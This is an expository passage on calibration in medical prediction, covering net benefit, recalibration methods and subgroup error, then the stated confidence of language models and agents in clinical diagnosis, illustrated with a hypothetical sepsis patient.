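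At a threshold of 5%, the same predictions would have a net benefit of 0.053. But the hospital could get the same net benefit by treating everyone with a fever, so the model would still add nothing. A useful model has to have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one.

The threshold therefore has to come from clinical judgement about the treatment, and clinicians disagree. In discussions about ADNEX, clinicians in several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for advising more extensive surgery. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. They object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as sensitivity plus specificity, because this treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

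To show how much miscalibration can matter, the 2019 paper describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, in two million people in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUC, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, choosing NICE Framingham for its higher AUC would mean selecting 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, instead of the 110 selected by QRISK2.

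### Correcting the stated risks

The simplest correction is to add the calibration intercept to every patient's log-odds. Adding −0.81 lowers the predicted 20% risk to 10%, which is below the 15% threshold, so the hospital stops advising antibiotics for the 1,000 patients. If the model had predicted a 40% risk for Mrs Hall, the correction would lower it to 23%, and she would still get antibiotics. The correction does not change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same.

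This method estimates only one number, so it needs the least data, but a small sample can still give a misleading estimate. With 100 cases of sepsis among 1,000 patients, the true risk could plausibly be between 8% and 12%. With 10 cases among 100 patients, it could be between 5% and 18%, and the hospital wouldn't know whether these patients' true risk was above or below the threshold.

A shift in the intercept can't correct a wrong slope. The table shows what happens when the hospital recalibrates the model on both groups of 1,000 patients:

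| Stated risk | Observed proportion | After correcting the intercept | After correcting intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 20% |

Correcting only the intercept gives the right total number of predicted cases, but it makes the lower risk too low and leaves the higher one too high. Correcting the slope as well, known as logistic recalibration, fixes both. This requires data from patients across a wide range of predicted risks, including enough patients at the low end who had the outcome. The fit is perfect in this example because an intercept and a slope can always match two groups, but some error would remain with real data.

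Isotonic regression replaces each predicted risk with the observed proportion among patients with similar predicted risks, while ensuring that a higher predicted risk never gets a lower corrected one. It does not assume that the errors follow a straight line in log-odds. Suppose that three groups of 100 patients have predicted risks of 20%, 25% and 30%, and that 10, 14 and 12 of them, respectively, have sepsis. The last two proportions are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a risk of 13%. The model then no longer ranks patients in one of these groups above patients in the other.

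Isotonic regression needs more data than logistic recalibration, because each step in its corrected risks depends only on the patients near it. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that logistic recalibration usually worked better with fewer than about 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did as well or better with more. Isotonic regression may need more than 1,000 patients when the outcome is rare.

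Isotonic regression doesn't always correct miscalibration. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, the highest predicted risks were still too high after the correction. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which gave extra weight to one of the outcomes. But with enough data, isotonic regression should remove most of that distortion, so too little data may also have contributed.

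The most demanding option is to re-estimate the whole model on local patients, as researchers did in Innsbruck. This can change how the model ranks patients as well as their predicted risks, but it requires nearly as much data as building a model from scratch.

Van Calster and colleagues show what logistic recalibration did to ADNEX:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
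| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Share classified correctly at a 10% threshold | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The share of women classified correctly fell by ten percentage points, although the predicted risks had become more accurate. Raising the predicted risks moved 13 more women with cancer and about 105 more with benign tumours above the threshold. In simple accuracy, these count as 13 successes and 105 failures. In net benefit at a threshold of 10%, one detected cancer has the same weight as nine unnecessary operations, so the added benefit and harm almost balance and net benefit barely changes.

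ADNEX was clearly miscalibrated, but correcting it made almost no difference to the value of decisions at this threshold, so miscalibration does not always harm patients. Miscalibration matters when it moves many patients across the threshold in the wrong direction, as it did for the sepsis model.

Good calibration also doesn't make a model useful. After its correction, the sepsis model gives each of the first 1,000 patients an accurate 10% risk and recommends treating none of them. The hospital could have made the same decision without the model. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found a similar effect in real data. Models that predicted a broader range of risks were more useful for one hospital's patients, and the researchers conclude that a model needs enough spread in its predictions as well as good calibration.

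### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose that 250 of the first 1,000 patients have weakened immune systems, which the model doesn't take into account:

| Patients | Number | Had sepsis | Original risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened immune system | 250 | 55 (22%) | 20% | 10% |
| Others | 750 | 45 (6%) | 20% | 10% |

The corrected model is perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 patients but wrong for both groups. For the patients with weakened immune systems, it is worse than the original model. Their original risk was nearly right and led to antibiotics, but their corrected risk is less than half the true figure, so they receive none. The overall O:E ratio, ECE and calibration curve can't show this because they combine all patients with the same stated risk.

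The hospital could add immune status to the model or recalibrate each group separately. Treating only the 250 patients with weakened immune systems would have a net benefit of 0.021, higher than treating everyone or no one. But separate recalibration needs enough cases in each group, and the model is often least reliable for the smallest groups.

Calibration within subgroups is a better test than the AUC for each subgroup, which researchers sometimes report instead, according to *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of 48 studies on fertility treatment. A subgroup's AUC partly reflects how much its members' risks vary. If all the women in a group have similar chances of a live birth, no model can rank them well, even if their predicted chances are exactly right. None of the 48 studies reported calibration within subgroups.

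### One patient

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) call a model strongly calibrated if its predicted risks are right for every possible combination of its inputs, such as age, kidney function and medicines. They describe this goal as "utopic". Even ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain few patients or none.

The calibration of a predicted risk can't be checked on a single patient. A patient either has sepsis or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with a predicted risk of 20%, 40% or 60%. Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies, so the hospital has to look at a group of similar patients, and the frequency it finds depends on which similarities it chooses. For example, 30% of patients over 70 with a fever might have sepsis, while the proportion among those who also have a raised lactate might be 50%.

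Two well-calibrated models can therefore disagree about the same person. The corrected sepsis model gives a patient with a weakened immune system a 10% risk, and a model that included immune status would give her 22%. Both are perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 patients. The second is more useful because it uses more relevant information, but it also averages over differences it doesn't measure.

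*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, found that models with similar overall performance could give very different predictions for the same person. The uncertainty around the predicted risk was wide for some patients, particularly with random forests, the type of model behind the ImmunoScore. Mrs Hall's doctor should treat a prediction of 40% as the frequency among similar patients, and ask whether anything she knows about Mrs Hall sets her apart from them.

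### Missing calibration reports

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) adopt an existing description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. They argue that clinicians and patients act on the stated risk itself, that any type of model can rank patients well but give inaccurate risks, and that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. They add that disease rates, referral patterns and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time, so even a carefully built model can be miscalibrated where it is used.

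Correcting one or two numbers in a model can fix poor calibration, while poor discrimination usually requires better inputs. But a hospital has to find the calibration error first, and the developer can't correct the model in advance for a hospital whose patients it has never seen.

Research still concentrates on discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models that predict death after heart surgery, in more than 220,000 adults. Machine learning raised the AUC from about 0.82 with EuroSCORE II, an established score, to about 0.83, but did not improve calibration.

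Many studies don't report calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 12 of 169 studies assessed it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, which covers studies up to 2026 on complications after abdominal surgery, found that 9 of 45 explicitly assessed calibration and 7 analyzed net benefit. Assessment was more common for kidney transplant models. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* found that 70 of 156 reports assessed calibration, but only 11 gave a slope or an intercept.

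Some fields routinely report calibration. Of the 24 studies reviewed in *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, 20 assessed it, as did all seven in *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke*. However, none of the seven stroke studies reported a calibration slope, an intercept or a Brier score, and five used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed numbers of events are larger than chance would explain.

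Both papers by Van Calster and colleagues advise against this test. A poorly calibrated model can pass it in a small study because there are too few patients to detect the error. If the hospital had checked only 20 patients with a stated risk of 20%, it would have expected four cases of sepsis, and finding two could easily have been chance. The model would have passed even though it stated twice each patient's actual risk. *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* reports that some researchers declared their models acceptable on this test alone.

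Omitting calibration is less serious in a study that only tests a model on patients like those it was built on. The average predicted risk will then almost always match the observed rate, so a calibration check mainly detects overfitting. But many models are never tested any other way, which leaves a hospital with no other evidence about them. Reviewers don't always notice the omission either. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* lists eight earlier reviews that assessed classification and discrimination without mentioning calibration.

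Asking researchers for missing calibration results may not help. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven models that predict outcomes for dialysis patients with peritonitis, an infection of the lining of the abdomen. Four had no published calibration results, and none had a published calibration slope or intercept. The reviewers asked each study's corresponding author for both numbers. Five replied, but none could supply them.

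## Confidence stated by language models

A language model can also attach a percentage to its own answer. If Mrs Hall's agent writes "pneumonia, 95% confident", her actual chance of having pneumonia is a different quantity and may be much lower, but her doctor might mistake one for the other.

### Confidence in an answer and a patient's risk

A patient's risk, such as the ImmunoScore's 40%, is the probability that she has a disease or will have an outcome. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being correct, and it doesn't measure how ill the patient is. If the agent reports 99% confidence that Mrs Hall's NEWS2 is 6, about 99 of every 100 scores it reports with that confidence should match the charts.

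A model's confidence in its answer is easiest to confuse with the patient's probability of disease when the answer is a diagnosis. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with Mrs Hall's findings have pneumonia, and no other disease accounts for more than 15. The correct answer to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" is pneumonia, and 95% confidence in that answer could be justified. Her probability of having pneumonia would still be 60%, and a doctor who mistook the 95% for that probability might stop looking for other diagnoses.

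*Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes unknown values from normal ones. A language model reads the values for a risk score from the patient's record, and fixed rules calculate the score. If the model's confidence in a value is low and the value could change the decision, the software asks the clinician to confirm it. In a test with 30% of values missing, treating the missing values as normal gave the correct result in 89.9% of cases. Asking the clinician for them raised this to 99.7% and required about two questions per case.

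### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any commercial model because it requires only the text output. But a model produces "95%" the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the number may have little to do with how often the model is right. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompts, including a warning about penalties and an instruction to reason step by step. Most didn't improve calibration, but asking for several possible answers with a probability for each lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.419 to 0.356 on open-ended questions.

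Developers can also read the probabilities that the model calculates for its next token. For a multiple-choice question, they take the model's score ℓ for each option's letter and convert the scores into probabilities:

probability of option k = e^(ℓₖ) ÷ Σ e^(ℓⱼ)

The softmax function converts a model's scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four options into probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The calculation requires access to the scores, which some companies withhold. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5. The four probabilities add up to 100% even if every option is wrong. When a model answers in free text, "pneumonia" and "community-acquired pneumonia" split the probability between them, although a doctor would treat them as the same answer. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, note more generally that the probability of a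 piece of text is not directly the probability of the decision it expresses.

Token probabilities aren't comparable between models either. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, measured confidence as the margin by which a model favoured its answer, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose with the margin in every family of models, but a margin of 3 meant different things in different models. The study also concludes that calibration does not follow from accuracy, because the margins of two similarly accurate models separated right from wrong answers by 9.5 and 3.1 points. This difference is weak evidence, since the second model's family used a narrower range of margins.

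A third method is to run the model several times, with some randomness, and measure how often its answers agree. Suppose 20 runs on Mrs Hall's case return "pneumonia" eight times, "community-acquired pneumonia" six times, "heart failure" four times and "pulmonary embolism" twice. Counting exact wording gives "pneumonia" a confidence of 40%. Grouping the answers by meaning combines the two pneumonia answers and gives 70%. Sampling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it needs at least ten runs for a reliable estimate, according to Byun and colleagues. Ten short answers to an open-ended question took about 72 tokens, compared with 40 for one answer with a stated percentage. But twenty runs of an agent like Vivaldi, at 132,000 tokens each, would take about 2.6 million. Sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because all the answers then agree.

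Developers can train an estimator on questions with known answers to predict when the model is right. The estimator may be a modified version of the model, an added component, or a separate model that reads the output. The first two require access to the model's internals, and all three require answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. An estimator can fail on questions that differ from those it was trained on.

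### Overconfidence in every model tested

Byun and colleagues tested eight open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on three public sets of questions about medical images. They measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
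| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 | 2 | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3 | 8 | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 | 38 | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no better calibrated overall. Accuracy and confidence both rose by about nine points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, so the gap between them stayed the same. In LLaVA-NeXT, the gap widened from 21 to 28 points. These results cover models of up to 38 billion parameters and don't show whether much larger commercial models have the same problem.

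### When the evidence or the right answer is missing

A system's confidence should fall when it has less information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test this with 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. They added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing or ambiguous, but did not remove any details. Confidence barely changed, and accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that confidence is insensitive to the loss of clinical information, but a model that still has every finding has little reason to lower its confidence because of a general warning.

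In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
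| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-5 was close to perfectly calibrated on average for the original questions. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong answer about 81% of the time, and its average confidence fell by only 12 percentage points. It was less likely than the other models to choose a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence, doing so on 18.6% of the questions, compared with about 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3.

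The wording of the replacement option probably made these results look worse. "Insufficient information" was not strictly true, because the questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, which was missing from the list. But the wording doesn't justify high confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

Llama 3's two measures of confidence also diverged widely after the removal. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probability for the chosen answer was only 28%, not much more than the 25% for a random guess among four options. The paper doesn't report token probabilities for the original questions, so it is unclear whether removing the answer lowered them.

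In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to classify mammograms, then replaced each mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or left it out. "None of the above" was always an option, and was the right choice when there was no mammogram. MedGemma-4B never chose it on BI-RADS, the scale that radiologists use to report suspicious findings. The model assigned a category every time the mammogram was missing, with a confidence of about 95 out of 100.

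The models' high confidence had little to do with the mammograms. Qwen2-VL-7B chose "none of the above" for 92% of the missing mammograms but also for 63% of the real ones, so it was often right about the missing ones only because it usually chose that option. InternVL3-8B distinguished them best, at 91% and 14%. Yet no model classified the real mammograms as accurately as always naming the most common category, which would have been right 59% of the time. Merely shuffling the options and adding fillers such as "Not Assessable" changed at least 40% of the answers.

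### A confidence score that never varies

A system can have the right confidence on average and still give a doctor no help in finding its mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| System | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| B | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. A doctor who uses system B can check the 20 answers with low confidence and find 16 of its 20 mistakes. With system A, checking 20 answers at random would find about four mistakes. The AUC reflects this difference if it is calculated by comparing right and wrong answers, instead of patients with and without a disease, and ties count as half. System A then has an AUC of 0.5 and system B about 0.88.

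Some commercial models vary their stated confidence almost as little as system A does, but their confidence is also too high. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash photographs from 318 people with skin problems. Each model rated its confidence in up to three diagnoses from 1 to 5. For the leading diagnosis, the models' average ratings were 4.1 to 4.2, with standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5. The ratings barely correlated with dermatologists' confidence about the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist only when the model's confidence was low would miss many of the difficult cases.

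The cases dermatologists find difficult may not be the ones a model gets wrong, so a more direct test would compare the model's confidence in its correct and incorrect leading diagnoses. Across all the diagnoses the models listed, those with higher confidence ratings matched dermatologists' diagnoses more often, but this may be largely because the models rated their second and third guesses lower. Even among diagnoses given the top rating of 5, at least one dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis for only 67% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's.

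### What recalibration can and can't correct

Developers can recalibrate a model's confidence much as they would a predicted risk, using earlier answers marked right or wrong. Byun and colleagues found that Platt scaling, a method close to logistic recalibration, worked much better than changing the prompt. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions.

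However, Platt scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer with high confidence still ranks above a right one with low confidence. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on closed questions, the AUC was 0.522 before and after scaling. The scaled confidence matched the model's overall accuracy far more closely, but it was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

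Improving how confidence scores rank answers requires new information. Byun and colleagues compared models' answers about each image with their answers about a slightly altered version to estimate whether an answer depended on the image. Adding this estimate raised the AUC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models. The gains were larger on open-ended questions and inconsistent on closed ones. The method required 20 extra answers per question.

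Challenging the model can also produce new information. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*) first warned the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes, then challenged its answer in another prompt. A second language model read the exchange and assigned a new confidence. On 1,179 closed questions about medical images, this lowered the ECE of the medical model LLaVA-Med from 0.44 to 0.26, and that of three other small models by 29% to 45%. The average AUCs were still only 0.55 to 0.59.

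### Training a model to estimate its confidence

Training can improve both calibration and how well confidence ranks the answers, but the improvement in ranking may not carry over to new questions. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had models answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target confidence. They repeated this with the image blacked out and with the wrong options replaced, to teach the models to lower their confidence when they lost useful evidence.

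The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, trained on questions from OmniMedVQA. The last column is the Brier score of a system that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUC after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
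| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.640 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

On OmniMedVQA, the trained model separated right from wrong answers very well, although its ECE rose slightly. On PMC-VQA, it was barely better than the constant. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, it was worse than the constant and ranked its answers about as well as chance. The much lower ECE on these two sets therefore came mostly from lowering confidence in general rather than from recognising wrong answers. The constant is a demanding comparison because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance, but it shows how little the model had learned about individual answers.

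Tang and Chen instead added a component that assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the model doesn't have to write the answer as text. They compared it with a text-writing version built on the same medical model and trained on the same images. The new version cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten and made similarly accurate predictions, except in counting blood cells, where the text-writing version did better. The tests used only 126 to 200 cases for each type of task. The new version also learned from more labels per image, which could explain part of the gain. The researchers say the results are not evidence that the model is ready for clinical use.

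Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small language models to argue for their diagnoses. The models first learned to list the findings and possible diagnoses, then to defend the leading diagnosis against the others, and finally to give a conclusion and state how certain it was. On 897 case reports, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.6 out of 100 for correct diagnoses, up from 22.4 without training. The same model scored 31.7 when trained on the correct diagnoses alone, so training on arguments added about one point.

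The arguments had a larger effect on reasoning quality. Other language models scored it at 72.8, compared with 63.7 after training on diagnoses alone. Clinicians who rated 50 cases without knowing which system had written each response also preferred the structured arguments. These results don't show better calibration, because the judges rated whether the stated certainty seemed appropriate, and the study did not compare that certainty with how often the diagnoses were right. Better arguments could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, as apparently supportive citations seemed to do in the CORA experiment.

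### The strongest models

Most of these medical studies tested small open models. The commercial models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on exam questions; GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on skin photographs; and Claude Haiku 4.5 on reading risk score values from notes. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the other flagship models of late 2026.

Newer flagship models may be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test that is not specific to medicine, reports an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.169 for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But newer models are not always better calibrated, as the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. The test appeared in July, before GPT-6 Astra, so it does not cover that model. It also can't show how any of these models would respond to a missing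 lactate or a missing X-ray, and GPT-5's results on MedMCQA show that good average calibration can disappear when the correct answer is not among the options.

### From examination questions to patient records

Exam writers choose a question's details so that one listed answer is correct. A patient's record may omit the decisive finding, contain an old error copied from note to note, or fit two diagnoses equally well. A model is therefore likely to be right less often on records than on exams. If developers recalibrate a model on exam questions it answers correctly 80% of the time, its confidence on those questions will average about 80%. If it is right about only 50% of real patients and its raw confidence doesn't fall, its recalibrated confidence will still average about 80%.

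Calibration can vary even between sets of exam-style questions. Senoglu and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an earlier method for training a model's stated confidence, on Qwen2-VL-7B. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the questions became harder, from 0.068 on OmniMedVQA to 0.229 on PMC-VQA and 0.360 on MedXpertQA.

Ambiguous cases may cause the same problem within a single test. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions, its answers were all correct, but its average confidence was only 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, its confidence was still 72.8%, but it was right in only four of nine trials. With so few trials, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 14% to 79%, so the drop in accuracy may be partly due to chance.

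One remedy is to train a model's confidence on incomplete cases. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gives a model the same problem with different amounts and combinations of evidence, and trains its confidence to match how often it succeeds with each set of evidence. A model trained this way should report lower confidence in Mrs Hall's diagnosis before her blood test results arrive than after, if the results make the right answer easier to find.

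Hospitals would have to check on their own records whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes how to do this for questions with a fixed list of answers. The researchers took the highest token probability among the options as the model's confidence and compared it with the model's accuracy. They also asked every question in two wordings to see whether performance depended on the phrasing. But a doctor might ask an open question, and the right answer might not be on a list prepared in advance.

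## Uncertainty across several steps, and when to defer to a clinician

A well-calibrated confidence in one answer isn't enough to judge an agent's advice, because the advice depends on every step that led to it. Suppose Mrs Hall's agent takes six steps: it reads the triage observations, finds the lactate, finds the allergy letter, retrieves a guideline, calculates NEWS2 and writes the advice. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

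0.95⁶ = 0.735

About one run in four would therefore contain an error. With twenty such steps, only 36% of runs would be free of errors. For 95% of six-step runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right 99.1% of the time.

### Why step accuracies can't simply be multiplied

Real steps aren't independent, because they use the same information. Suppose the agent opens the record of the wrong Mrs Hall in 5 of 100 runs, which makes every step wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is right in 95 runs, and so is the whole workflow, which is much better than the 73.5% expected if the steps were independent.

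Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps:

probability that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates, and ρ is the correlation between their successes. For two steps that are each right 95% of the time, the chance that both are right is 90.3% with no correlation, 92.6% with a correlation of 0.5 and 95% with a correlation of 1. A negative correlation lowers that chance below 90.3%. In the paper's extreme example, a single coin toss decides both steps, so each succeeds half the time. They succeed together half the time if both need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails, but multiplying their success rates gives 25% in both cases.

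Multiplying the success rates is correct when each rate is the chance that a step succeeds after all the earlier ones have succeeded. If developers measured the 95% by testing each step on correct inputs, 73.5% may be about right. If they counted errors in complete runs, the rates already include errors carried over from earlier steps, and multiplying them counts the same misread record several times.

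Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in non-medical tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, successes were positively correlated in both models tested, and multiplying across steps underestimated reliability after the first few. In chains of questions, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions.

Zhu and colleagues audited medical multi-agent systems and found that unsupported observations usually appeared when an agent first read the case. In one pathology case, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the subsequent discussion amplified the mistake.

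A checking step can repair some errors. If a check corrected half of the faulty runs and spoiled none of the good ones, the six-step workflow would succeed 86.8% of the time instead of 73.5%. But the reviewer has to read Mrs Hall's chart, because if it reads only the agent's summary, it will rely on the same misreading. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes a way to decide where to check, by passing an estimate of uncertainty from each agent to the next. On 300 MedQA questions, this improved detection of errors in intermediate steps, although another language model decided which steps were wrong.

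### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

An agent also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. A model received ten possible diagnoses and then one finding at a time. After each finding, it could wait or submit a final diagnosis. Three other language models marked the earliest point at which the findings ruled out all the alternatives, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same point. That point came after 21 findings on average.

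At each turn, the researchers calculated the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, which they call gold belief. They separately calculated the probability that it would submit rather than wait. They took both measurements in a copy of the conversation to avoid influencing the model's decisions.

The table shows results for four of the nine models, with and without extended thinking. Accuracy covers only the cases in which the model submitted a diagnosis.

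| Model | Thinking | Submitted too early | Accuracy | Gold belief at submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 99.1% | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 99.7% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 49.7% | 55.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 99.6% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 36.6% | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | On | 94.1% | 36.8% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 24.6% | 70.5% | 43.9% |
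| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 97.3% | 28.5% | 16.2% |

Qwen3-8B submitted so early that it did little better than a random guess among ten options. The larger and newer models waited longer, but thinking made them submit early in nearly every case, and their accuracy fell sharply.

The models' medical knowledge was sounder than their decisions about when to stop. In runs that reached the point of sufficient evidence, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. Yet rearranging the findings before that point changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, even though models that reached it in both orders gave the diagnoses almost the same probabilities. Confidence alone is therefore an incomplete guide to which diagnoses are wrong. A predictor of wrong diagnoses that used confidence and the amount of evidence had an AUC of 0.845, which rose to 0.879 when it also used the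 model's tendency to submit and how much its confidence had shifted between turns.

When the researchers blocked every early submission until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. No hospital could do this, because it requires knowing in advance which finding settles the diagnosis. The researchers built a practical version that retrieves notes on distinguishing similar diseases, asks the model to review each proposed diagnosis in a separate call, and checks that the findings the model quotes are in the record. This version raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points across five models. In a test on 200 cases, removing the review lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the notes lowered it by 9 to 14.5.

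"Too early" is a strict label here. Waiting did no harm in the experiment, whereas Mrs Hall's doctor should give antibiotics before ruling out every alternative. Language models also decided when there was enough evidence, and people with medical training reviewed only 200 of these judgements. But the drop in accuracy with thinking doesn't depend on that label, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model that reasons for longer will also wait for more evidence.

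### Whether agreement is evidence

Agreement among agents, which developers often treat as a sign that an answer is safe, is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and all three are wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, three agents are no more accurate than one, and all three are wrong in 20% of cases. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes shared errors to common training data, the wording of prompts and the agents' influence on one another.

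Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens when one small model, Qwen3-8B, answers each question eight times:

| Questions | Unanimous at the first attempt | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, a unanimous answer was usually wrong. A doctor who doesn't know how hard a case is for the model can't tell which row applies to her patient.

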